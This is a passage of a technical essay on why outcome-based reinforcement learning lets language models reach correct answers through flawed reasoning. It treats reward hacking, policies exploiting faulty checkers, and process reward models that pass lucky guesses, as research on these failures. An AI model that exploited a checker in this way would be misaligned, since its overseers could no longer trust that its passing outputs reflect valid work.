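Xu acknowledges that the theory describes optimal policies, not the course of training, and lacks systematic empirical validation. During training, random sampling and noisy updates constantly disturb the policy. Xu suggests this is one reason training drifts and repeated runs give different results. But unless the noise favours spurious solutions, it explains only why a policy might move between V, S1 and S2, not why it would settle on S1 or S2.

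### Are shortcuts easier to learn?

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect models to move towards spurious solutions. They distinguish two kinds of information in a question. The causal feature, C, is the logic needed to derive the answer. The shortcut feature, S, is a pattern that correlates with the right answer only in the training data, such as a particular word or the length of a sentence.

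Their argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that, in the training data, the causal feature doesn't help predict the reward once the shortcut is known, as in the biased training set of Mishra and colleagues, where the right option was always A. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal feature, meaning that a randomly initialised model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

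Under these assumptions, their theorem states that outcome-based training admits a solution in which the model's internal representation, Z, satisfies

$$I(Z; C \mid S) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The equation means that the representation contains no information about the logic beyond what is in the shortcut.

Such a solution can exist without training finding it. To argue that training will find it, Chen and colleagues rely on the shortcut being easier to learn and on gradient-based training tending to find simple solutions. They represent this tendency with an objective that favours predicting the reward while retaining little information about the question, and they acknowledge that real training does not use this objective. Their version of the least-effort premise is more precise than Xu's, but they assume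 it rather than derive it.

The assumption about ease of learning also fits reasoning models poorly. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, not from random initialisation. Such a model may know the pairing argument as well as it knows the total, in which case V is no harder to learn than S2. Chen and colleagues depart from their definition in their own experiment, where they treat recalling the standard rules of arithmetic as almost effortless because the model learned them in pre-training.

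They also derive a lower bound on the error of a model that relies entirely on a shortcut. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with the correct logic, and δ the smallest average loss on the others. The expected loss on a new distribution that covers all these types is then at least

$$(1-\eta)\,\delta$$

If η is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1. Adding more training examples of the same types does not lower this bound, because η stays the same. But the bound assumes a model that already depends on the shortcut, so we cannot use it to estimate how often training produces such a model.

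Chen and colleagues tested the theory on 472 competition problems, both in their original form and with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. With outcome supervision, Qwen2.5-7B solved 79.24% of the original problems and 43.64% of the altered ones. Models with outcome supervision often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. With supervision of each step, Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.06% of the original problems and 73.35% of the altered ones.

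The comparison suggests that the type of supervision matters. However, Chen and colleagues give no scores for the models before this training, so outcome supervision may have created the reliance on familiar rules or merely failed to remove it. Because applying the old rule to an altered problem usually gives a wrong answer, the experiment measures how models cope with unfamiliar rules, not how often they reach right answers through bad reasoning.

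### The pull towards the starting model

With a KL penalty, the tie between V, S1 and S2 disappears. The policy that maximises the outcome reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty's coefficient. The exponential multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference model. Suppose that this model writes V 10% of the time, S1 10%, S2 30% and wrong answers 50%. If β is small, the optimal policy almost never gives a wrong answer, and it writes V about 20% of the time, S1 20% and S2 60%. Dymetman calls the limit of this policy the filtered model, because it is the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out.

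*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that the penalty depends on the policy and the reference model, but not on which responses are correct. The penalty therefore preserves spurious reasoning as readily as valid reasoning. Staying close to the reference model limits how much more often the policy can exploit a faulty checker, but the exploitation rate is guaranteed to be low only if the reference model's rate is low.

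Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends towards the equally successful policies that are closest to the starting model in KL divergence. This happens because the model learns from its own outputs, so training mainly reweights what it already tends to write. Supervised fine-tuning can instead train it to give answers it would rarely have given before.

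In one of their experiments, a small network saw handwritten digits and had to answer even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit. Several answers therefore tied by design: for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all earned the same reward. At similar accuracy, reinforcement learning disturbed the network's earlier skills less than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did. The loss of those skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting network.

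Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four training methods on science questions with Qwen2.5-3B. The two methods that used the model's own outputs changed the model less than the two that used fixed data, whether or not the methods also learned from wrong answers. This supports their explanation, although they measured the loss of earlier skills and not the quality of reasoning.

In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence preserved earlier skills even better than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning had not found the closest policy exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest optimal policy, but only under certain conditions. One condition, which neural networks do not necessarily meet, is that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of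 its members.

Even in a very simple model, ordinary gradient ascent can change the proportions. Give each of V, S1, S2 and the wrong answer its own adjustable score, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward J with respect to the score of solution i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is its probability and $r_i$ its reward. With the starting probabilities above, J is 0.5, so the score of S2 rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and that of V at only 0.05. S2 appears more often, so training reinforces it more, and its lead grows. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the policy writes S2 about 89% of the time and V and S1 about 5% each. The proof by Shenfeld and colleagues avoids this effect because it treats each update as a complete refit to the correct samples, which keeps their proportions intact.

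Researchers have observed such concentration in real training. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty leaves the relative proportions of correct responses unchanged, yet trained models give less diverse outputs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures the loss of diversity as a fall in the effective number of kinds of solution, which is the exponential of their entropy. The paper counts only valid solutions, but applying its formula to all three correct solutions here gives a fall from about 2.6 to 1.5.

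Dymetman traces the concentration to a limit on what the network can represent. If the network cannot reproduce the filtered model exactly, it may have to choose between accuracy and the original proportions. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one policy is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064.

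Neither mechanism depends on whether the reasoning is valid. If V had started at 30% and S2 at 10%, the softmax calculation would have ended with V at 89%. The result of that calculation depends on which correct solution the starting model writes most often, which probably varies by question. For a famous sum, that solution may be a recalled total with a loose justification, but on an unfamiliar problem the model may seldom reach the right answer without working it out.

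In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the earliest steps, whereas a general bias towards shortcuts would have made it fall. This may be because a network uses the same parameters for every question. Training favours valid reasoning on questions where flawed reasoning often leads to wrong answers, and the effect may carry over to questions where both kinds of reasoning reach the right answer.

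## When does an added reward term remove the bad solutions?

If V, S1 and S2 earn the same answer-only reward, the obvious remedy is to add a second term that rewards V more. In theory, this works if the checker behind the term can distinguish V from S1 and S2, and if the term outweighs whatever else in training favors S1 or S2. A checker that passes S2 can at most help remove S1.

### How small can a tie-breaking term be?

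Xu's Proposition 3.2 covers the case where two tokens, a₁ and a₂, are both optimal after some text. For any ε above zero, there is a new reward function that differs from the old one by at most ε at every token and gives a₂ a strictly higher optimal value than a₁. The proof reuses Xu's earlier construction to raise the optimal value of a₂ by ε/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the optimal value of a₂ is about 0.0005 higher than that of a₁, so a policy that maximises the new reward exactly will choose a₂.

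Xu uses the proposition to explain why a small bonus for a required format, or a small penalty for length, can change a model's behaviour abruptly. But the proposition guarantees only that some suitable reward exists, not that a particular bonus is suitable. The proof also works with a₁ and a₂ swapped. If V starts with a₂ and S1 with a₁, a checker that overrates S1 by 0.0005 does as much harm as favouring V by the same amount does good.

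A length penalty could easily go wrong in this way. Xu argues that only the most concise correct solutions are optimal under it. Suppose V takes 120 tokens, S2 takes 100 and S1 takes 60, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are then 0.988, 0.990 and 0.994. The penalty therefore selects S1, and a correct guess with no reasoning would score even higher.

### The three solutions under a KL penalty

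Proposition 3.2 describes a policy that maximises only the reward. Most methods for training language models also include a KL penalty, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), although some drop it. With the penalty, each solution's optimal share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model's correct solutions are 25% V, 60% S1 and 15% S2, and β is 0.05. All three get the same outcome reward, so it cancels out. V and S2 also get a bonus b for passing the step checker. This bonus multiplies their weights by exp(b/0.05), which is about 1.22 for a bonus of 0.01 and about 7.39 for a bonus of 0.1. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% gives the following optimal policy.

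| Bonus | V | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 1% | 37% |

A bonus of 0.01 can break the tie and still barely change the policy, because the effect depends on the ratio of the bonus to the KL coefficient β. Reducing the probability of S1 to 1% takes a ratio of about 5, which means a bonus of 0.2 with the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath* (0.04) and 0.005 with the one from *DeepSeek-R1* (0.001). S1 never disappears entirely, because *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to everything the reference model might write. The paper presents this as protection against a collapse in diversity, but it also preserves bad solutions.

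The ratio of V to S2 stays at 5 to 3 regardless of the bonus, because both pass the checker. As the bonus grows, their shares approach 62.5% and 37.5%. The bonus therefore more than doubles the shares of both valid reasoning and the spurious reasoning that the checker misses.

Lowering β makes a given bonus more effective, but it also affects accuracy and diversity in ways that vary by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested β values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. At 0.3, Pass@8 on the PantryPlan task was 0.825, slightly above the 0.797 of an alternative method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the MathIR task, the same β gave only 0.207, against 0.816 for the rehearsal method.

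Resetting the reference model during training also strengthens the bonus. The survey describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy because the accumulated penalty would otherwise stall training. DeepSeek-AI did something similar every 400 steps. If the policy reaches its optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the weights by the same factors. Ten stages with a bonus of 0.01 therefore give the same result as one stage with a bonus of 0.1.

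Without a KL penalty, the ratio of V to S2 does change. In the simple softmax model, where each solution has its own adjustable score, the gradients for the three scores are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_V} = b\,v\,s_1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{S2}} = b\,s_2\,s_1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{S1}} = -b\,s_1(v+s_2)$$

where v, s₁ and s₂ are the current shares. The bonus multiplies every gradient, so its size affects how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes. V starts ahead of S2 and gains more from each update. By the time S1 has fallen to 1%, V has about 87% and S2 about 12%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to the goal of maximising expected reward, and notes that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

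### What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

Suppose the checker also rejects V at random 10% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the pairing argument. V then earns an average bonus of 0.9b, while S2 still earns b. With β at 0.05, the optimal shares become:

| Bonus | V | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| 0.18 | 51% | 5% | 44% |
| 0.26 | 49% | 1% | 50% |
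| 1 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |

Valid reasoning peaks at a bonus of about 0.18. Below that, increasing the bonus mainly removes S1. Above it, S1 is already rare, and increasing the bonus mainly rewards S2 for passing slightly more often than V.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general condition for when a noisy checker does more good than harm. It depends on Youden's index, which is the share of good solutions that the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones that it accepts:

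$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

(This J is different from the expected reward above.) If the index is positive, training drives the bad solutions towards extinction, and errors mainly slow this decline. If it is negative, the bad solutions take over. Which solutions count as bad depends on what the designer intends. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

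In the example, the checker accepts 90% of valid solutions. It accepts S2 but not S1, and S2 starts as 15 of the 75 percentage points of flawed solutions, so the false positive rate is 20% and the index is 0.7. As S1 disappears, S2 makes up more of the remaining flawed solutions and the false positive rate rises. At a bonus of 0.18, S2 accounts for 90% of them, the index is zero, and V's share peaks. A positive index at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay positive if some kinds of bad solution pass the checker more often than others.

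In this example, consistent errors do less damage than random ones. Suppose the checker always rejects V on one question in ten and always accepts it on the rest. With a very large bonus, V almost vanishes on the questions where it is rejected but keeps 62.5% on the others, or about 56% overall. With random errors, S2 earns slightly more than V on every question, so a very large bonus removes V from all of them.

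Some evidence suggests that flawed checkers need not make matters worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on coding tasks with test suites that accepted some incorrect programs but still separated right from wrong on average. The share of wrongly accepted programs drifted down in one of the three families tested and stayed flat in the other two, although the theory predicts that it should eventually disappear. The average does not show that nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that static analysis could have flagged.

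### When obeying costs accuracy

A tie-breaking term can be small only if the desired behaviour costs nothing. Suppose a policy answers 80% of questions correctly if it ignores the user's constraints, but only 70% if it obeys them. If it obeys on a share q of questions and earns a bonus λ each time, its expected reward is

$$0.80 - 0.10\,q + \lambda q$$

Without a KL penalty, the best q is 0 if λ is below 0.10 and 1 if λ is above it. A bonus of 0.05 therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. The threshold is higher if obedience is unreliable. If a policy obeys 90% of the time when it tries to and 10% of the time by accident when it doesn't, λ must exceed 0.10/0.80, or 0.125.

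The average can also hide differences between questions. If obeying does not reduce accuracy on half of the questions but reduces it by 20 percentage points on the other half, the average drop is still 10 points. But a bonus of 0.15 would then make the policy obey only on the first half.

Such losses of accuracy are realistic, since the constraints in MathIF made most models worse at mathematics. Even some apparent tie-breakers involve a trade-off. Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker is a reward from Aggarwal and Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which a solution misses its requested length. Missing it by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, as much as a 30-point fall in the chance of a correct answer. In the example above, obeying a length request would earn more reward despite a 10-point loss of accuracy if the alternative missed the target by more than about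 333 tokens.

### Additive, gated, constrained and lexicographic forms

A reward or objective can combine correctness with a second criterion in several ways. An additive reward sums them. A gated reward gives credit for one only if the other holds. A constrained objective maximises one while keeping the other above a set level. A lexicographic objective maximises the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties between policies. The table compares these methods without a KL penalty, where "correct" and "obeys" are each 1 or 0.

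| Form | Objective | If obeying costs nothing | If obeying lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | correct + λ × obeys | Obeys for any λ > 0 | Obeys if λ > 0.10 |
| Compliance bonus gated on correctness | correct × (1 + λ × obeys) | Obeys for any λ > 0 | Obeys if λ > 0.143 |
| Correctness gated on compliance | correct × obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Constrained | highest accuracy with at least 90% compliance | Obeys at least 90% of the time | Obeys 90% of the time, with accuracy of 0.71 |
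| Lexicographic, accuracy first | accuracy, then compliance | Obeys | Never obeys |
| Lexicographic, compliance first | compliance, then accuracy | Obeys | Obeys |

Gating the bonus on correctness raises the threshold because an obedient policy earns the bonus only on the 70% of questions it gets right, but it also prevents the policy from earning anything by obeying and giving a wrong answer. An additive reward ranks output D (wrong answer, process score 2/3) above output B (right answer, process score 1/3) if the process score has a weight above 3. Gating the process score on correctness keeps B above D at any weight.

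A gate can also remove useful feedback. On a question that is too hard for the model, a bonus gated on correctness cannot teach it to obey, but an additive bonus can. Gating correctness on compliance causes a similar problem early in training. If the model obeys 10% of the time, and 70% of its obedient solutions are correct, only 7% of all its solutions earn a reward. About 31% of groups of 16 solutions would then contain no rewarded solution, and those groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update except through the KL penalty.

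With a constraint, the designer sets the required level of compliance instead of its weight λ in the reward. Training can enforce the constraint by raising λ while compliance is too low and lowering it while compliance is too high. In the example, λ settles near 0.10, where obeying and ignoring the instructions earn the same reward. Every mixture of the two is then optimal for the additive reward, and the constraint selects the one with 90% compliance. But near that point, a small change in λ can switch the optimal policy between always obeying and always ignoring the instructions, so training may oscillate.

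The lexicographic form with accuracy first is the limit of an additive reward as λ shrinks towards zero, and it most closely matches the idea of a tie-breaker. It requires the designer to know which policies tie in accuracy. With 16 solutions to a question and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 10 percentage points, so training could easily treat a behaviour that lowers accuracy as if it didn't. Allowing a small loss of accuracy would help, but would make the objective a constrained one.

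All these forms depend on what the checker can detect. Replacing "obeys" with "passes the step checker" gives V and S2 the same score in every row of the table, so combining the terms differently cannot distinguish them.

### Why potential-based shaping leaves ties in place

In reward shaping, designers add intermediate rewards to help a policy learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that does this without changing which policy is optimal. It starts from a potential Φ(s), which is any numerical score for the text so far, and adds a reward each time the text grows from s to s′:

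$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole solution of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every finished solution has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the prompt but not on the solution.

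Suppose Φ estimates the chance that the text so far will lead to the right answer, and γ is 1. The potential is 0.5 at the prompt and zero at the end of both solutions. In V, it rises to 0.8 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, so the added rewards are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9, which sum to −0.5. In S1, it falls to 0.4 after the first step and rises to 0.6 after the second, so the added rewards are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.6, which also sum to −0.5. With the outcome reward of 1, both solutions earn 0.5 in total, so they are still tied.

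The tie also remains under a KL penalty. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the shares stay at 25%, 60% and 15%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) states that potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. If that set includes policies that write S1 before shaping, it still includes them afterwards.

Shaping may still speed up learning. When γ is 1, the shaping rewards remaining from any point in a solution sum to −Φ of the text so far, whatever the model writes next. If Φ is a good estimate of the expected outcome, subtracting it can make updates less noisy, because a token then gets credit for doing better than expected from that point rather than for a good start. This changes how quickly the policy finds a correct solution, but adds no lasting incentive to produce a valid one.

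Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary for a general guarantee. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate why using loops. If an agent can return to an earlier state, shaping must not reward it for looping, so in the undiscounted case the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero. Text has no loops, because each token makes it longer, so the shaping rewards must instead have the same total for every finished solution to a prompt.

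Ordinary step scores do not meet this requirement. With γ = 1, any such scores can be written as differences in potential by letting Φ be the total score so far. But a finished V then has a higher potential than a finished S1, so the shaping terms do not sum to the same constant for both. A process reward can therefore remove S1, but it also loses the guarantee, so an error in the step scores can make a bad solution optimal.

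### What entropy regularisation changes

If tiny changes in the reward can cause large changes in the optimal policy, one response is to make the policy less sensitive. Entropy regularisation does this by rewarding randomness. It adds α times the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, where entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable. The optimal policy then takes a softmax form:

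$$\pi^*_\alpha(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q^*_\alpha(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

where the optimal value Q* now includes future entropy bonuses. There is only one such policy, and its probabilities change smoothly with the reward.

Xu proves that if two rewards differ by at most ε, the next-token probabilities of their optimal policies differ in total variation by at most

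$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The optimal values still move by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the softmax then changes in total variation by at most 1/(2α) times that amount. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, a change of 0.001 in the reward moves at most 5% of the probability. With α = 0.05, the bound is 100%, so it allows any change. For a choice among complete solutions with no discounting, the bound is ε/(2α), so the same reward change with α = 0.05 moves at most 1% of the probability.

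This smoothness is unrelated to quality. Suppose the policy chooses among V, S1 and S2 with an entropy bonus on that choice. With only an outcome reward, each gets one third of the probability. With α = 0.05 and an added reward of 0.1 for passing the checker, V and S2 each get about 47% and S1 gets 6%. S2's share is higher than in the KL example because entropy regularisation pulls towards equal shares rather than the starting model's shares.

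A larger α makes the policy smoother but also more likely to produce wrong answers. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct wrong solutions and three correct ones, with rewards of 0 and 1. At α = 0.05, the policy almost never produces a wrong one. At α = 0.2, each correct solution is about 148 times as probable as each wrong one, but the wrong ones together still get 69% of the probability. Xu acknowledges that a softmax policy gives some probability to subtly flawed text if its value is nearly optimal.

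The KL penalty has the same smoothing effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that it equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favours what the reference model would write:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$$

This is why the bonus of 0.01 moved only about 5% of the probability in the example above. Regularisation limits the effect of small changes to the reward, whether they are errors or useful tie-breaking terms. An arbitrarily small bonus can switch the optimal policy only when there is no regularisation.

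### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a training reward can be used in place of the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the training reward but lowers the true one, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for V and 0 for everything else, and the training reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for passing the checker, which wrong answers fail. A policy that writes V half of the time and a wrong answer otherwise gets an average training reward of 0.55 and an average true reward of 0.5. A policy that always writes S1 gets a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The rewards are hackable because the second policy has a higher training reward but a lower true reward than the first.

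If every policy had to write the same solution each time, these rewards would be unhackable. The training reward ranks V and S2 first, then S1, then the wrong answer, so it never puts a bad solution strictly above V. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable stand-in that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. (A trivial reward gives every policy the same score, and equivalent rewards rank all policies identically.)

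However, language models can mix solutions in any proportion, and over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Because of this linearity, if two such rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they must rank all policies the same way. Restricting the set to policies close to optimal for the training reward does not avoid this result, because the set still contains enough slightly different mixtures for the argument to apply.

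Adding a step reward or a compliance reward therefore cannot by itself guarantee safety. As long as the combined reward is non-trivial and ranks some policies differently from the true one, some improvement in training reward makes the model worse. However, training may never make that particular change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition even covers cases where the better policy has a low training reward, and optimisation is unlikely to find such a policy. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and name constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to maximising a reward alone.

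Another difficulty with a learned checker is that developers usually measure its accuracy on existing solutions, while training creates new ones. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises a theoretical analysis of when a reward model with low average error on its training data ensures low regret. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. If the data cover every possible action, a small enough error ensures low regret. But the required error depends on how rare the rarest action is, so it is usually too small to reach in practice.

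Suppose a process reward model scores everything correctly except a flawed style of reasoning, S3, which it overrates by 1. If the starting model writes S3 once in 10,000 solutions, the average error on its outputs is only 0.0001. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy could write S3 every time. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 does not prevent this, because S3's weight still grows by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Overrating S3 by about 0.46 would be enough to give it half the probability.

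The analysis includes a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's preferences and training applies a KL penalty. If every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is unlikely enough to give, a reward model can predict preferences accurately on the reference model's outputs and still lead to a policy with high regret. Lukas expects real language models to meet this condition because they give almost every possible response a tiny probability.

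The result applies less directly to a step checker whose score has an upper limit. The rarer a bad answer is, the more the reward model must overrate it to overcome the KL penalty. If S3 started with a probability of one in a trillion and β were 0.05, the reward model would have to overrate it by about 1.38 to raise that probability to one half, which is impossible if the score can contribute at most 1. The analysis is also a worst-case one, showing that a harmful reward model with low error can exist, and Lukas leaves open how often training produces one.

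## Do rewards for correct steps produce valid reasoning?

A step reward can remove spurious solutions only if its checker detects them. In experiments, such rewards have usually raised accuracy, but less evidence shows that they make reasoning valid. Part of the problem is that many checkers learned to judge steps from final answers.

### Where step labels come from

Developers train a process reward model on solutions with a label for each step. People provided the earliest labels. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) describes an early comparison on mathematical word problems by Uesato and colleagues (2022). Training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced flaky reasoning, and supervising the steps greatly reduced these errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 hand-labelled steps.

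Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as *Math-Shepherd* estimated them by sampling. They cut a solution off after step k, let a model finish it N times, and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

$$\hat q_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a(y^{(j)}) = a^*]$$

where $y^{(j)}$ is the j-th completed solution. This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is true. Suppose the model in the worked example remembers the total, 5050. Seven of eight continuations might then end in 5050 after output B's false claim that there are 101 numbers, and seven of eight after output A's sound pairing. Both steps get a label of 0.875. On a problem that the model cannot finish, a perfectly sound first step gets 0.

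In Wen and colleagues' notation, a label from sampling is roughly α after a valid step and β after a flawed one, so it distinguishes valid steps from flawed ones only if α is greater than β, which is also the condition under which an outcome reward already favours valid reasoning. Labels from sampling are therefore least informative about validity on the problems where the outcome reward fails.

A third source is a model that judges each step. It can reject a false premise even when that premise leads to the right answer. However, developers often show the model the correct answer, which could make it more likely to accept flawed steps that lead to that answer.

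### Lucky guesses and existing PRMs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* that PRMs typically learn from chains of thought selected by their final answers, so they may inherit the bias of the outcome reward. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-7B write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and coding problems. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, scored the validity of the steps. The solutions fell into four groups: sound reasoning with a right answer, sound reasoning with a wrong answer, flawed reasoning with a right answer (lucky guesses), and flawed reasoning with a wrong answer.

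Two existing PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B, then scored the solutions. Their scores correlated much more strongly with whether the answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. Lucky guesses scored about as high as sound solutions, and sound reasoning with a wrong answer scored about as low as solutions with nothing right.

Labels based on answers cannot fully explain this, because one of the two models was trained on PRM800K, which people labeled. That model may have learned to detect whether an answer looks right. Solutions with right answers mostly have right steps, so it could predict most human step labels this way without checking the reasoning. In addition, some of the test problems were coding tasks, which a mathematics PRM has not learned to judge.

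Wang and colleagues propose a reward that needs no step labels. It takes the policy's internal representation u at the end of each step, adds random noise, and pays more the less the predicted answer changes. A memorised answer would probably survive the noise too, so stability does not distinguish reasoning from recall. A second term compares the squared length of the representation with and without noise, in order to penalise uninformative steps. But the noise δ scales with the length of u, so this ratio averages

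$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u+\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = 1 + s^2$$

for every step, where s is a constant that sets the noise level. On average, the term therefore carries no information about what a step contains. The method raised the mean accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for GRPO, but higher accuracy is not evidence of sounder steps.

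### Rubrics against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues designed their reward to target specific flaws. They first had four annotators sort the false positives, or correct answers with unsound reasoning, from a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers. The most common flaw, with 34 of 131 labels, was skipping a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Miracle steps, in which a correct expression follows steps that do not lead to it, accounted for 21. The rest were rules inferred from a few cases, unproved assumptions, numerical coincidences and errors that did not affect the answer.

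In a sample checked by hand, 152 of this model's 403 correct answers (38%) were false positives. When this model's results were pooled with those of the rubric-trained model described below, the rate ranged from 14% on MATH500 to 53% on OlympiadBench, with 41% on AIME 2024 and 45% on AMC 2023. The annotators were strict and would fail a solution just for missing a check on a denominator.

Larger models made such errors too. On 32 questions, GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 among 27, Claude Sonnet 4 had 11 among 26, and o4-mini had 12 among 25. Mang and colleagues chose these questions because every correct answer from their small model had been a false positive, so the figures don't estimate how often the larger models reason badly in general. They also note that o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

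Their checker, the rubric reward model, took three stages to build:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric had to accept any valid method, require explicit links between steps, and demand a complete argument instead of a few examples. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong.
- Gemini scored a range of solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. In a manual check of 1,320 scores, 12 were too high and 7 too low.
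- A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - |s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{target}}|/10$.

The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.693. An untrained Qwen3-4B given only a description of the six flaws reached 0.549, and an existing PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, reached about 0.38. However, only the rubric model had learned from Gemini's scores and had a rubric for each problem. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher. Using Gemini to score every step directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

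They then trained the same starting model twice on about 9,000 problems, once with the outcome reward and once with the rubric score instead. On AIME 2024, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 solutions had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The model solved 26.7% of the problems after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. When only the answer had to be right, the rates were 57.9% and 83.9%, so much of the improvement was in finding right answers.

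Gemini wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model, but the hand-checked sample suggests it did not. Gemini accepted 8 of 152 false positives from the outcome-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained one. It was too strict with both models, and annotators considered 93 of the 388 solutions it rejected sound.

The effect on reasoning looks less dramatic in the same sample. With four responses per question from each model, sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but false positives hardly changed (152 and 153). False positives fell from 38% to 33% of correct answers, a difference that chance could explain. Rubric training seems to have added sound solutions without removing many flawed ones. The rubric-trained model reached correct answers on more questions (139 against 121). If the additional questions were harder, the raw shares understate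 its improvement.

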